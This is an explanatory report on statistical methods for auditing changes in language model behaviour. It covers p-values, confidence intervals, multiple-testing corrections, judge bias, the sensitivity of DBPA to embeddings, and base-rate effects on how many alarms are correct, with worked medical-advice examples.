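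Arawjo ran similar simulations for samples of 15 to 100 items and built the results into evalstats, a free Python package that chooses a method based on the type and amount of data. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. When two systems answered the same pass-or-fail questions, no bootstrap method produced 95% intervals that contained the true value 95% of the time, even with 100 questions. This casts some doubt on Kaplan's intervals, which come from resampling 30 or 35 questions, although the comparisons of models with themselves did not produce excess false alarms.

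The package calculates a p-value for such data with a form of McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the two versions disagree. If nothing has changed, a switch from refusal to compliance is as likely as the reverse. Suppose an auditor sends 100 prompts once to each version, and five switch from refusal to compliance while none switch back. The p-value is then 0.03. With four switches it would be 0.06, and neither value depends on how many prompts stayed the same.

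Comparing a system with itself cannot reveal errors in the scoring. Many auditors have another language model, called a judge, score the replies. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a comparison as long as they are the same before and after the change. This condition always holds when the auditor compares an unchanged model with itself. But if a judge prefers long replies and an update makes the model more verbose without making it more helpful, the scores will rise. A test that had exactly the intended type I error rate in the simulation will then show an improvement that human readers would not see.

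Arawjo simulated judges with biases of this kind and found that ordinary tests on their raw scores produced far too many false positives, even when the judge agreed closely with human raters. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". Arawjo proposes having people score a random sample of at least 15 replies, estimating the judge's bias from it, and correcting the test accordingly. In the simulations, the corrected tests had false positive rates close to 5%, provided that the sample was random.

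## Why can a p-value mislead on its own?

A test can have exactly the intended false alarm rate and still produce a misleading p-value. Suppose three auditors test the same update with different numbers of harmful requests, and each finds that the model's compliance rate rose from 4% to 6%. With 200 requests per version, the standard two-sided test for a difference between two rates gives a p-value of 0.36. With 1,000 it gives 0.04, and with 10,000 it gives less than one in a billion. One auditor reports no significant change, another a borderline change and the third a near-certain one, although all three measured a rise of 2 percentage points.

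The p-value combines the size of a change with the amount of data. The test divides the observed gap by its standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of requests. A large gap in a small sample and a small gap in a large sample can therefore give the same p-value:

| Requests per version | Rate before | Rate after | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.0% | 9.0% | 5.0 points | 0.04 |
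| 1,000 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 2.0 points | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 4.0% | 4.6% | 0.6 points | 0.04 |

If an auditor reports only "p = 0.04", readers cannot tell whether harmful compliance more than doubled or rose by about a seventh.

In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) issued a formal statement on p-values, the first time it had taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice. One of the statement's six principles is that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, admit that nothing in the statement was new and that statisticians had been giving the same warnings for decades with little success.

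### Reading p as the probability that nothing changed

People most commonly misread a p-value of 0.04 as a 4% chance that the model is unchanged. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 surveys of how researchers, students and professionals interpret such results. In one from 1986, 70 academic psychologists read about an experiment with a p-value of 0.01 and judged six false statements about it. Three of the statements were each accepted by between 60% and 86% of the psychologists. Specialists did little better in another survey, where only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability.

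Two audits described earlier show how far the p-value can be from the probability that nothing changed. Kaplan compared models with themselves, so the probability that nothing had changed was 100%, yet 3 of the 120 comparisons were significant at the 0.05 level. When Rauba and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a generator of image prompts, the average p-value was 0.37, but this does not mean there was a 37% chance that the two systems answer alike. To estimate the probability that nothing changed, an auditor also needs to know how often such updates change anything.

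Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests every assumption used to calculate it, including the assumption that nobody chose which result to present after seeing the p-values. A small p-value therefore does not show that the null hypothesis is the false assumption. A p-value of 0.001 may mean that the model changed, but it may also mean that the servers were busier on the second day, that the auditor treated repeated replies to the same prompt as independent, or that the auditor ran many tests and reported the one with the smallest p-value.

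### Reading a non-significant result as no change

In an audit with 200 requests per version and a p-value of 0.36, the 95% confidence interval for the change in harmful compliance runs from −2.3 to +6.3 points. Harmful compliance may have fallen or more than doubled, but an auditor who looked only at the p-value might wrongly write that the update did not affect safety.

Several audits can together give significant evidence of a change even when none of them does alone. Suppose five auditors each send 200 different requests to each version, and each counts 8 compliances before the update and 12 after it. None of the five has a significant result, and a reader could mistake this for strong evidence that nothing changed. Together, they counted 40 compliances in 1,000 requests before the update and 60 in 1,000 after it, which gives a p-value of 0.04. Greenland and colleagues give a similar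 example, in which five studies with a p-value of 0.10 each have a combined p-value of 0.01.

Treating a non-significant p-value as evidence of no change rewards weak audits. A developer who hopes to announce "no significant change" can make that result more likely by sending fewer requests. With 200 requests per version, the test misses a true rise from 4% to 6% about 85% of the time.

To show that a model is stable, an auditor needs a narrow confidence interval around zero. If 10,000 requests per version gave rates of 4.0% and 4.1%, the interval would run from about −0.4 to +0.6 percentage points, which would be good evidence against any change of a full point. Intervals also seem to make people less likely to misread a non-significant result as "no effect". In an Australian study that Lytsy and colleagues include, 39% of students who saw a non-significant test result made this mistake,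 compared with 13% of those who saw a confidence interval.

### Comparing verdicts instead of changes

Auditors often test several models and divide them into those that changed and those that did not. In *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, Gelman (2005) warns against explaining such a division before checking whether the effects differ significantly from each other.

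Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 harmful requests to each of two models before an update and another 1,000 after it. Compliance rises from 4% to 7% in model A (p = 0.003) and from 4% to 5.2% in model B (p = 0.20). Only the first rise is statistically significant, but the audit does not show that the update affected the two models differently. The rises differ by 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a test of this difference gives a p-value of 0.19. Gelman (2016), in *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses*, finds that even the seemingly huge gap between p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 is consistent with noise.

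Two studies of the same real effect often disagree about significance, even when both are well designed. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if each study has 80% power, one result will be significant and the other non-significant 32% of the time. Two studies can also find very different effects but have identical p-values.

In the role experiment by Rauba and colleagues, the comedian role changed GPT-4's answers significantly but not GPT-3.5's, while the robot role changed GPT-3.5's significantly but not GPT-4's. This does not show that the two models respond differently to the roles, because the paper includes no test comparing one model's change with the other's. Comparing large and small models by counting significant results has the same problem.

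A comparison of rates can avoid this problem by subtracting one model's change from the other's and reporting an interval for the difference. Thinking about significance seems to make such comparisons harder. In one study reviewed by Lytsy and colleagues, published researchers looked at two similar results with their confidence intervals. Of those who interpreted the results without mentioning significance, 94.7% correctly considered them similar, compared with 40.0% of those who mentioned it.

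### Testing many perturbations

The role experiment consisted of 72 tests, one for each combination of eight roles and nine models. If no role had any effect, a significance level of 0.05 would still produce 3.6 false alarms on average. The probability of at least one false alarm among m independent tests is the *family-wise error rate*:

1 − (1 − α)<sup>m</sup>

For 72 tests at the 0.05 level, this is about 97.5%.

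The number of tests can grow quickly. Arawjo describes a developer who has to choose the best of 40 combinations of eight models and five prompts, which gives 780 pairwise comparisons. If all 40 combinations were equally good and each comparison had a 5% false alarm rate, 39 comparisons would be significant on average.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% even if the tests are not independent. With 72 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.05/72, or about 0.0007, to count as significant. Rauba and colleagues recommend this correction for audits with many perturbations, but in their main results table they mark significance at the ordinary levels of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. Eighteen of the 72 p-values are below 0.05, but only two, for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B in the comedian role, are below 0.001, so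 at most those two would pass the corrected threshold.

Some of the other 16 results are probably real, because 18 significant results are five times as many as chance would produce on average. But we can't tell from the correction which ones are real.

The Bonferroni correction reduces power. Under a formula from Rauba and colleagues, each of 72 tests needs about 2.3 times as many outputs as a single test would to keep 80% power. To detect a rise from 4% to 6%, an auditor would need about 4,250 requests per version instead of 1,860. A permutation test also needs more shuffles. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so no result could meet the corrected threshold of 0.0007, however large the change. The auditor would need at least 1,440 shuffles.

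Arawjo considers Bonferroni too conservative for the many evaluations in which all comparisons use the same test questions, because errors in those comparisons tend to occur together. An auditor can also control the *false discovery rate*, which is the average share of false alarms among the changes the auditor declares. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05/m. The auditor then declares a change for that test and for every test with a smaller p-value.

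Suppose ten perturbations give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.03, 0.04, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Without a correction, six are significant at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.005, which leaves two. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure leaves four, because the fourth p-value, 0.018, is below its limit of 0.020 and all the later ones are above theirs. Benjamini-Hochberg is a good choice for screening, where the auditor will examine every flagged perturbation again. If a single false accusation would do serious harm, it is more appropriate to control the family-wise error rate, as Bonferroni does.

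Readers can't correct for multiple tests if they don't know how many were run. In its 2016 statement, the ASA asks researchers to disclose every hypothesis they explored and every p-value they computed. If an auditor tries 20 prompts on an unchanged model and publishes only the one with p = 0.03, that p-value is accurate but provides almost no evidence that the model changed.

### Why significant changes tend to look too large

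With 200 requests per version and compliance rates near 5%, an observed gap has to exceed about 4.3 points to be significant. If the true gap is 2 points, every significant estimate is more than twice as large as the true gap. Readers who see only significant results will therefore overestimate the change, even though the average of all the estimates is correct.

| Requests per version | Power for 4% to 6% | Smallest significant gap | Average gap when significant |
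|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15% | 4.3 points | 5.4 points |
| 1,000 | 54% | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 2,000 | 83% | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 5,000 | over 99% | 0.9 points | 2.0 points |

With 200 requests, the average significant result exaggerates the change by a factor of 2.7. About one in 75 has the wrong sign, so a model that has become less safe appears to have become safer. With 5,000 requests, nearly every audit gives a significant result and the exaggeration disappears.

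Exaggeration can also make a useless repair look effective. Suppose an audit with 200 requests per version finds a significant rise of 5.4 points, and the developer promises a fix but changes nothing. If the auditor repeats the audit with new requests, the expected rise is only 2 points, and the result will be non-significant about 85% of the time. The developer can then claim that the fix worked.

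Gelman (2017) attributes part of the replication crisis to researchers using significance tests to study small effects with noisy data. Small safety audits have the same problem. Corrections for multiple testing make it worse, because only larger estimates pass a stricter threshold. The best protection is a large enough sample, and the next best is to publish the estimate and its interval whether or not the result is significant.

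### How the choice of embedding changed DBPA's verdicts

A p-value also depends on what the test measures. Rauba and colleagues call large models "stable on medical roles" because none of these roles significantly changed the answers of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 in their main experiment. They then repeated the role experiment with three other embedding models, Jasper, Stella and Kalm. The table gives the effect size ω, with p-values below 0.05 in bold. The first column, for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, is identical to GPT-3.5's results in the main experiment, so the rerun probably used GPT-3.5.

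| Role | Ada | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | **0.07** | **0.07** | **0.03** |
| Nurse | 0.20 | **0.03** | **0.03** | **0.02** |
| Medical practitioner | 0.19 | **0.05** | **0.04** | **0.02** |
| Medical supervisor | 0.17 | **0.09** | **0.08** | **0.05** |
| Comedian | 0.24 | **0.36** | **0.31** | **0.23** |
| Robot from the future | **0.26** | **0.04** | **0.04** | **0.05** |
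| NeurIPS reviewer | **0.28** | **0.14** | **0.13** | **0.13** |
| Child | **0.33** | **0.48** | **0.41** | **0.35** |

With the Ada embedding model, three of the eight roles have a significant effect, and none of those three is medical. With the other embedding models, all eight roles do. An auditor using Ada would report that medical roles don't change GPT-3.5's answers, while one using Kalm would report that every role does.

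The p-values also seem to contradict the effect sizes, since an ω of 0.02 is significant with Kalm but an ω of 0.24 is not significant with Ada. The ω values that occur by chance must have been much lower with Kalm. This would happen if there were more answers per role, or if the similarities between embeddings fell into fewer of the intervals that the software uses to compute ω.

The results partly support Rauba and colleagues' conclusion that the relative patterns are "quite consistent" across embedding models and that their method captures real changes in meaning. The child role has the largest ω in every column, and with each of the three newer embedding models its ω is at least five times that of any medical role. But the robot role has a larger ω than every medical role with Ada and a smaller one than the doctor with Jasper and Stella. Rauba and colleagues also acknowledge that p-values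 and effect sizes are generally sensitive to the embedding.

The most sensible reading of this experiment is that medical roles probably change GPT-3.5's answers, but much less than asking it to act as a child does. Neither "stable" nor "all eight roles significant" describes this result well.

A second rerun changed the distance measure, comparing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the Euclidean distance and three versions of the *energy distance*, which compares the average distance between two samples with the average distances within each.

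| Distance measure | Medical roles with a significant effect | Other roles with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Energy distance (all three versions) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Euclidean | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Wasserstein | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Only the NeurIPS reviewer and the child have the same significance decision under all six measures, although the paper's overview describes the decisions as "consistent across measures". For the four medical roles and the robot, three of the six measures give a significant result. Even within the Jensen-Shannon column, the reviewer's ω of 0.30 is significant while the comedian's larger ω of 0.31 is not.

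Each of these tests can be valid on its own, but an auditor who tries four embedding models and six distance measures can choose among 24 verdicts for the same answers. The auditor should therefore choose one model and one measure before collecting the data, or report all 24 verdicts.

### Why enough samples will flag almost any hosted model

Most tests of change have the null hypothesis that two output distributions are exactly equal. For a hosted model, that hypothesis is often false even when nobody has updated the model. Server load and differences between server instances can alter the replies, so two sets collected on different days may come from slightly different distributions.

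Small differences are seldom significant in a small sample, but they will be in a large one. With a million requests per version, even a rise from 4.0% to 4.1% would be significant about 95% of the time. Mitra built Spark-LLM-Eval for test sets of hundreds of thousands or millions of examples, and reports effect sizes with the p-values because differences that do not matter in practice can be significant in a large dataset.

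The distributions behind these alarms do differ, so the alarms are not strictly type I errors. The mistake is to conclude that an update caused the difference or that the difference matters to users. A no-change floor shows whether the system varies as much without an update. Some tests also allow for a tolerance, so that they detect only larger changes.

Gelman objects to p-values in psychology because they can be interpreted only relative to a hypothesis of zero effect, which interests nobody in that field. The objection is weaker when a customer suspects a provider of secretly replacing a model, because even a harmless difference would then matter.

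### The case for keeping p-values

In 2019 an editorial in *The American Statistician*, a journal of the American Statistical Association (ASA), recommended that researchers stop using "p < 0.05" and the phrase "statistically significant". The ASA's president set up a task force because readers might mistake the editorial for official policy. The task force's reply to the editorial, *The ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (Benjamini, De Veaux and colleagues, 2021), defends p-values as important tools that researchers should not abandon. It is largely compatible with the ASA's 2016 statement, which says that nobody should base a decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The task force says that thresholds are helpful when somebody has to act, and that they should reflect the consequences of a wrong decision.

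Effect sizes, like p-values, can mislead on their own. In the embedding rerun, the doctor role has an ω of 0.21 with Ada and 0.03 with Kalm, but only the Kalm result is significant. An effect size has to be compared with the differences that noise alone would produce, and the permutation test provides that comparison. A rise from 4% to 6% with 200 requests per version could also be noise, because an unchanged model would show a gap at least as large in 36% of audits.

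An auditor who accuses a provider of changing a model also needs to know how often the method flags unchanged models. If the auditor tests 100 unchanged models every month, a significance level of 0.05 produces an average of five false accusations a month, while a level of 0.001 produces about one every ten months. An effect size alone does not guarantee any limit on false accusations. Greenland and colleagues strongly criticise how researchers use p-values, but they report that many statisticians think p-values summarise evidence needed to judge the error rates of decisions.

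Replacing p-values with confidence intervals would not end the confusion either. In another study that Lytsy and colleagues review, 562 Dutch students and researchers were asked whether six statements about a 95% confidence interval were true. Only about 2% recognised that all six were false, and experience made almost no difference. A fair conclusion is that an audit needs a p-value to decide whether to raise an alarm, and an effect size with an interval to decide how seriously to take the alarm.

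### What an audit report should state

Other fields already ask for more than a p-value. *High Impact = High Statistical Standards* quotes the *Publication Manual* of the American Psychological Association, which expects authors to report all the hypotheses they tested, with effect sizes and confidence intervals. It also quotes the medical journal editors' guidelines, which tell authors to avoid relying solely on hypothesis tests. AI evaluation is far behind. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 papers on benchmarks, and only 16% of them reported any statistics.

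A sound audit report gives the effect size, its confidence interval, the p-value, the sample size and the smallest change that the audit could reliably have detected. For the three auditors who observed a rise from 4% to 6%, these are:

| Requests per version | Change | 95% interval | p-value | Smallest change detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +2 points | −2.3 to +6.3 | 0.36 | 7.5 points |
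| 1,000 | +2 points | +0.1 to +3.9 | 0.04 | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | +2 points | +1.4 to +2.6 | under 0.001 | 0.8 points |

The confidence interval should be for the change itself. With 1,000 requests, the separate intervals for the two rates run from 2.8% to 5.2% and from 4.5% to 7.5%. Because they overlap, many readers would conclude that the rates do not differ significantly, but the interval for the change excludes zero.

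Greenland and colleagues want authors to give exact p-values unless they are very small. Asterisks, like those in the tables by Rauba and colleagues, don't show whether a result marked "below 0.05" had a p-value of 0.011 or 0.049, and a reader needs the exact value to correct for multiple tests.

Auditors should calculate the smallest detectable change from the planned sample size because, as Greenland and colleagues note, power calculated from the observed effect is only the p-value in another form. Even with high power, a non-significant result does not prove that behaviour is stable, since the data may still fit a worrying change better than they fit no change.

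The auditor also needs to report how many tests they ran, whether the p-values include a correction, how the scoring worked, and which embedding and distance they used, if any. For the smallest of the three audits, they could report the central result in two sentences: "Harmful compliance rose from 4% to 6% with 200 requests per version, a difference of 2 points (95% interval −2.3 to +6.3, p = 0.36). The audit would have detected a rise of 7.5 points 80% of the time, and a rise of 2 points only 15% of the time."

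## What counts as a false positive when some changes are wanted?

So far, an alarm has counted as false only if the two output distributions are equal. Many auditors use "false positive" more broadly, because they want a model to react to some changes and ignore others. A medical chatbot should change its advice when a patient's cholesterol rises, but not when the patient's name changes from John to Peter. Audits of AI behaviour use the term for three different events:

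- **A statistical false alarm.** The test declares a change although the output distributions are equal. This is the type I error.
- **An irrelevant response.** The model really does answer differently, but to a detail that should not matter.
- **A permitted change.** The behaviour really has changed, but the auditor has decided to allow it, because it is small or because the developer intended it.

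Suppose a model recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 80% of its answers about John and 70% of its answers about Peter, whose medical details are identical. With 1,000 answers about each man, a test will almost certainly detect the difference. The distributions do differ, so this is not a statistical false alarm. But the difference is an irrelevant response, and an auditor who counts irrelevant responses as false positives will record one even though the test was correct. If the hospital has decided to ignore differences of less than 15 percentage points, the difference is also a permitted change.

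Each problem needs a different remedy. A lower significance level reduces statistical false alarms. It can hide an irrelevant response but not remove it, because the model still treats John and Peter differently. To avoid alarms about permitted changes, the auditor has to test for something other than exact equality.

Models can respond strongly to irrelevant details. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed in the patient's social background but not in the clinical facts. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other patients. The differences remained after corrections for multiple testing, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Counting every response to background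 as a false positive would class the study's main findings as errors.

To measure statistical false alarms alone, an auditor needs data with no real patterns. The audit in *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) looks for types of question on which a model makes more errors than usual. The researchers shuffled the errors among the questions 50,000 times, so any pattern the audit then found was a false alarm. Shuffling cannot measure responses to irrelevant details, because somebody has to decide which details are irrelevant.

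### Control and target perturbations

Rauba and colleagues ask the user to make that decision in advance. *Control perturbations* are changes to the prompt that should leave the answers alone, and *target perturbations* are changes that should alter them. The auditor tests each one with distribution-based perturbation analysis (DBPA), which gives it a p-value, and computes two rates:

FPR(α) = number of control perturbations with p < α / number of control perturbations

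TPR(α) = number of target perturbations with p < α / number of target perturbations

Suppose five control perturbations have p-values of 0.03, 0.15, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, and five target perturbations have p-values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.60. At a significance level of 0.05, the false positive rate is 1/5 and the true positive rate is 3/5. At 0.02, the rates are 0 and 2/5, and at 0.25 they are 2/5 and 4/5.

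Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every α from 0 to 1 gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic curve). It starts at the bottom left, where the auditor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the auditor flags everything. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, summarises it in one number:

AUC = ∫ TPR(α) d[FPR(α)]

The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen target perturbation has a lower p-value than a randomly chosen control perturbation, with ties counting as half. In the example, the target has the lower p-value in 19 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.76. The AUC is 1 when every target has a lower p-value than every control, and about 0.5 when the p-values are unrelated to the labels.

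Engineers normally use ROC curves to judge a detector. Rauba and colleagues use them to judge the language model instead, and interpret a high AUC as a sign that the model responds to the right changes. But a missed target can mean either that the model did not respond to an important fact or that the auditor collected too few answers to detect its response. Likewise, a flagged control can mean either that the model responded to something irrelevant or that the result was a statistical false alarm.

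### The cardiovascular case study

Rauba and colleagues applied the measure to advice on cardiovascular disease. They described patients with varying features to each model and asked for recommendations based on guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England. The control perturbations changed the patient's name or another feature that should not affect the advice. The target perturbations changed cholesterol or diabetes status to move the patient into a different risk level.

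A conference poster by Rauba and colleagues gives an AUC of 0.65 for Mistral 7B, 0.56 for Phi-3 mini and 0.43 for MagicPrompt, the image-prompt generator. It also has a table of the true positive rates of eight models at five allowed false positive rates, with the highest in each column in bold.

| Model | 1% allowed | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2% | **6%** | **23%** | **29%** | 34% |
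| Phi-3 mini | **5%** | 5% | 15% | 20% | 35% |
| SmolLM 135M | 4% | 5% | 15% | 20% | **43%** |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 3% | 9% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 15% | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 1% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 25% |
| MagicPrompt | 0% | 0% | 9% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 17% |

Phi-3 is the best model when the allowed false positive rate is 1%, and Mistral is the best at 5%. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the choice of model may depend on the allowed rate. They find that the AUC has no meaningful interpretation on its own and recommend using it only to compare models or systems in the same setup.

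The gaps in the table may be too small even for that. The paper doesn't state how many perturbations each rate is based on. If there were 100, Phi-3's lead over SmolLM at 1% would come from a single perturbation, and Mistral's 8-point lead at 5% would be only about 1.4 standard errors, assuming the two results are independent.

The ranking also doesn't look like one of medical competence. GPT-3.5 never does better than chance, meaning that its true positive rate never exceeds its false positive rate. SmolLM, with only 135 million parameters, beats it in every column. This may be because DBPA compares whole answers. The paper prints four sample answers about one patient, and all four recommend giving up smoking, eating better and exercising, while only two mention cholesterol-lowering drugs. If a higher cholesterol level makes a model add a statin to such a list, most of the answer stays the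 same and its embedding may hardly change.

Another problem with choosing a model by the allowed false positive rate, α, is that α is a setting of the audit, not of the model. Phi-3 gives a patient the same advice whether the auditor uses 0.01 or 0.05. A hospital that buys a spam filter, by contrast, sets the filter's threshold and so gets the false positive rate it chose. When choosing a model, a hospital would learn more from how much each model's advice changes with the patient's name and how much with cholesterol.

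### Who decides what should matter?

The error rates are accurate only if the changes are labelled correctly. The paper prints one pair of prompts about John, a 70-year-old Chinese smoker with high cholesterol. The prompts differ only in his body mass index, which is 30 in one and 29 in the other. The paper does not label this change as a control or a target.

Lowering John's BMI from 30 to 29 is best treated as a control. NICE's *Identifying and assessing overweight, obesity and central adiposity* generally classes a BMI of 30 as obesity and 29 as overweight, but obesity starts at 27.5 for people with a Chinese background, like John, so he is in the same class either way. NICE also tells doctors to offer a statin to people without cardiovascular disease if their ten-year risk is 10% or more according to the QRISK3 calculator. *Comparative Effects of Time-Restricted Eating and the Ketogenic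 Diet* lists BMI among the calculator's inputs, but John's age, smoking and cholesterol probably put him well above 10% at either value. For a white patient whose risk is almost exactly 10%, the same change would be a target, because it could move him into a different weight class and remove the reason for offering a statin.

The prompt never states John's sex, so his name is the only clue to it. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, derived separate equations for men and women. Changing John to Peter is a sound control, but if an auditor changes John to Mary, a model that follows the guideline may be right to answer differently.

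Auditors can make their labels more reliable by designing cases with the labels in mind. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), clinicians wrote cases in which the patient's sex carried no information about the diagnosis. They used placeholders for words such as "he" and "she", so filling these in changes nothing else. For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), researchers instead asked a language model to swap the gender in existing texts, "making no other changes". The model may not follow that instruction, so an auditor who uses this method should compare the two texts.

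Another approach is to check whether the change affects experts' decisions. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite medical cases to alter the patient's gender or make the tone more colourful or uncertain. Physicians and five language models then decided whether each patient should stay at home, see a clinician, or get a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case. To check the assumption that the rewrites should not change these decisions, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority decision was the same before and after the rewrite. On these cases, the rewrites lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

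The physicians' own accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but this is weak evidence of their consistency because the researchers had selected cases in which the majority's answer did not change. The drops in the models' accuracy are more informative because the researchers did not select cases by the models' answers. Gourabathina and colleagues also acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no decision does not prove that two descriptions are clinically equivalent.

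A false positive rate measured on one set of controls may not hold for another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a detector of AI-written text with a threshold that gave 1% false positives on benchmark human text. On web pages from before the GPT-3.5 models, which the paper treated as human-written, the detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. Likewise, a model's false positive rate of 5% on name changes doesn't show how it reacts to spelling mistakes.

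### More answers can make the ranking worse

The two rates depend on k, the number of answers per prompt. Suppose each answer either recommends a statin or does not, and two models each recommend a statin 50% of the time at baseline. Model A's rate changes by 20 points for every target and by 2 points for every control. Model B's rate changes by 10 points for every target and does not change for any control. The table shows the share of perturbations that a standard test comparing two rates would flag at the 0.05 level.

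| Answers per prompt | Model A: targets | Model A: controls | Model B: targets | Model B: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 6% | 29% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 15% | 99% | 5% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 81% | over 99% | 5% |
| 50,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 5% |

Model A looks much better than model B with 100 answers but much worse with 10,000, although neither model has changed. An auditor who kept collecting answers would eventually flag every control for model A, and both of its rates would approach 100%.

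The AUC also becomes uninformative once the samples are large enough. A permutation test with 999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.001, so all of model A's targets and controls end up with this p-value, every pair is a tie, and the AUC falls to 0.5. A model that responds ten times as strongly to cholesterol as to a name would then have the same AUC as one that responds equally to both.

A tiny reaction to every control is quite likely in practice. All four sample answers in the paper mention John by name. If the auditor changes the name to Peter, most answers will contain a different name, so the output distributions will differ even if the advice is identical. With enough answers, DBPA may detect this difference through the embeddings. The auditor can prevent this by replacing every name in the answers with the same placeholder before computing the embeddings.

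### Ranking by effect size instead

An auditor can avoid this problem by ranking the perturbations by effect size. As k grows, the estimates for model A converge to 20 points for the targets and 2 points for the controls, so the two groups separate more clearly and the AUC calculated from effect sizes approaches 1.

This leaves the auditor without a threshold that has a known rate of statistical false alarms. With 20 answers per prompt, a control with a true effect of 2 points will show a gap of at least 20 points in either direction about a quarter of the time.

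With DBPA, the auditor also has to subtract the average shuffled ω before ranking anything, or the order may be misleading. In the preprint's paraphrase experiment, Rauba and colleagues report an average ω of 0.25 for SmolLM and 0.27 for GPT-2, but about twice as many of SmolLM's results were significant.

A large change in the text is not always important, so the auditor should preferably measure the effect on a score that matters, such as the share of answers that recommend a statin. A reasonable rule is to flag a perturbation only if its p-value is low and its effect exceeds a minimum that the auditor set before collecting the data.

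### How many alarms are right?

An auditor who monitors many updates wants to know what share of alarms are correct. The false positive rate is instead the share of unchanged systems that trigger an alarm. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the *base rate*, which is how often an update makes a real change.

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 updates and 10 of them contain a real change. A test with 80% power detects 8 of the 10. At a significance level of 0.05, it also raises about 50 false alarms among the 990 others. Only 8 of about 58 alarms are right, or 14%. This share is the *positive predictive value*, also called precision. If π is the base rate,

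share of alarms that are right = π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

Odds are often easier to work with. Before the test, the odds that an update contains a real change are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies these odds by power/α = 0.80/0.05 = 16. They become 16 to 99, which is again a 14% probability that the change is real. If 100 of the 1,000 updates contained a real change, 64% of alarms would be right, and if 500 did, 94% would be.

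Detectors of AI-written essays have the same problem. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a hypothetical detector with a false positive rate of 5%, applied to 10,000 essays of which 100 are AI-written. It correctly flags 95 essays and wrongly flags about 495, so only 16% of its flags are right. If half the essays were AI-written, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right.

A test with a poor ratio of true to false positives is nearly useless when real cases are rare. *Euston* (2026) describes a language model trained to be less willing to agree with false mathematical statements. On a balanced benchmark, the model flagged false statements 27.5 percentage points more often than true ones. But if only 1% of statements were wrong, about 1.5% of its "this is false" flags would be correct, compared with 1% if it flagged statements at random.

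A good AUC can hide this weakness, because the AUC does not depend on the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) finds that major validation studies of pretrial risk scores typically report an AUC but rarely report the share of "high-risk" flags that are correct at the thresholds in use. The cardiovascular case study has no natural base rate, because the auditor chooses how many controls and targets to include.

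Repeating the test on fresh outputs removes most statistical false alarms. Of the 8 correct alarms, about 6.4 would be significant again, compared with about 2.5 of the 50 false ones, so 72% of the confirmed alarms would be right. Repeating the test doesn't remove alarms about permitted changes, because those changes are real and will be detected again. Suppose all 1,000 updates alter the model's wording slightly, and 10 also make it more willing to help with harmful requests. A test sensitive enough to detect any change in wording raises 1,000 alarms. None of them is a statistical false alarm, but only 1% involve the behaviour the auditor is worried about.

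### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A stricter significance level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. The table shows this trade-off for 1,000 updates, 10 of which contain a real change that the test detects with 80% power at the 0.05 level.

| Significance level | Real changes found | Real changes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
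| 0.10 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 99 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 50 | 14% |
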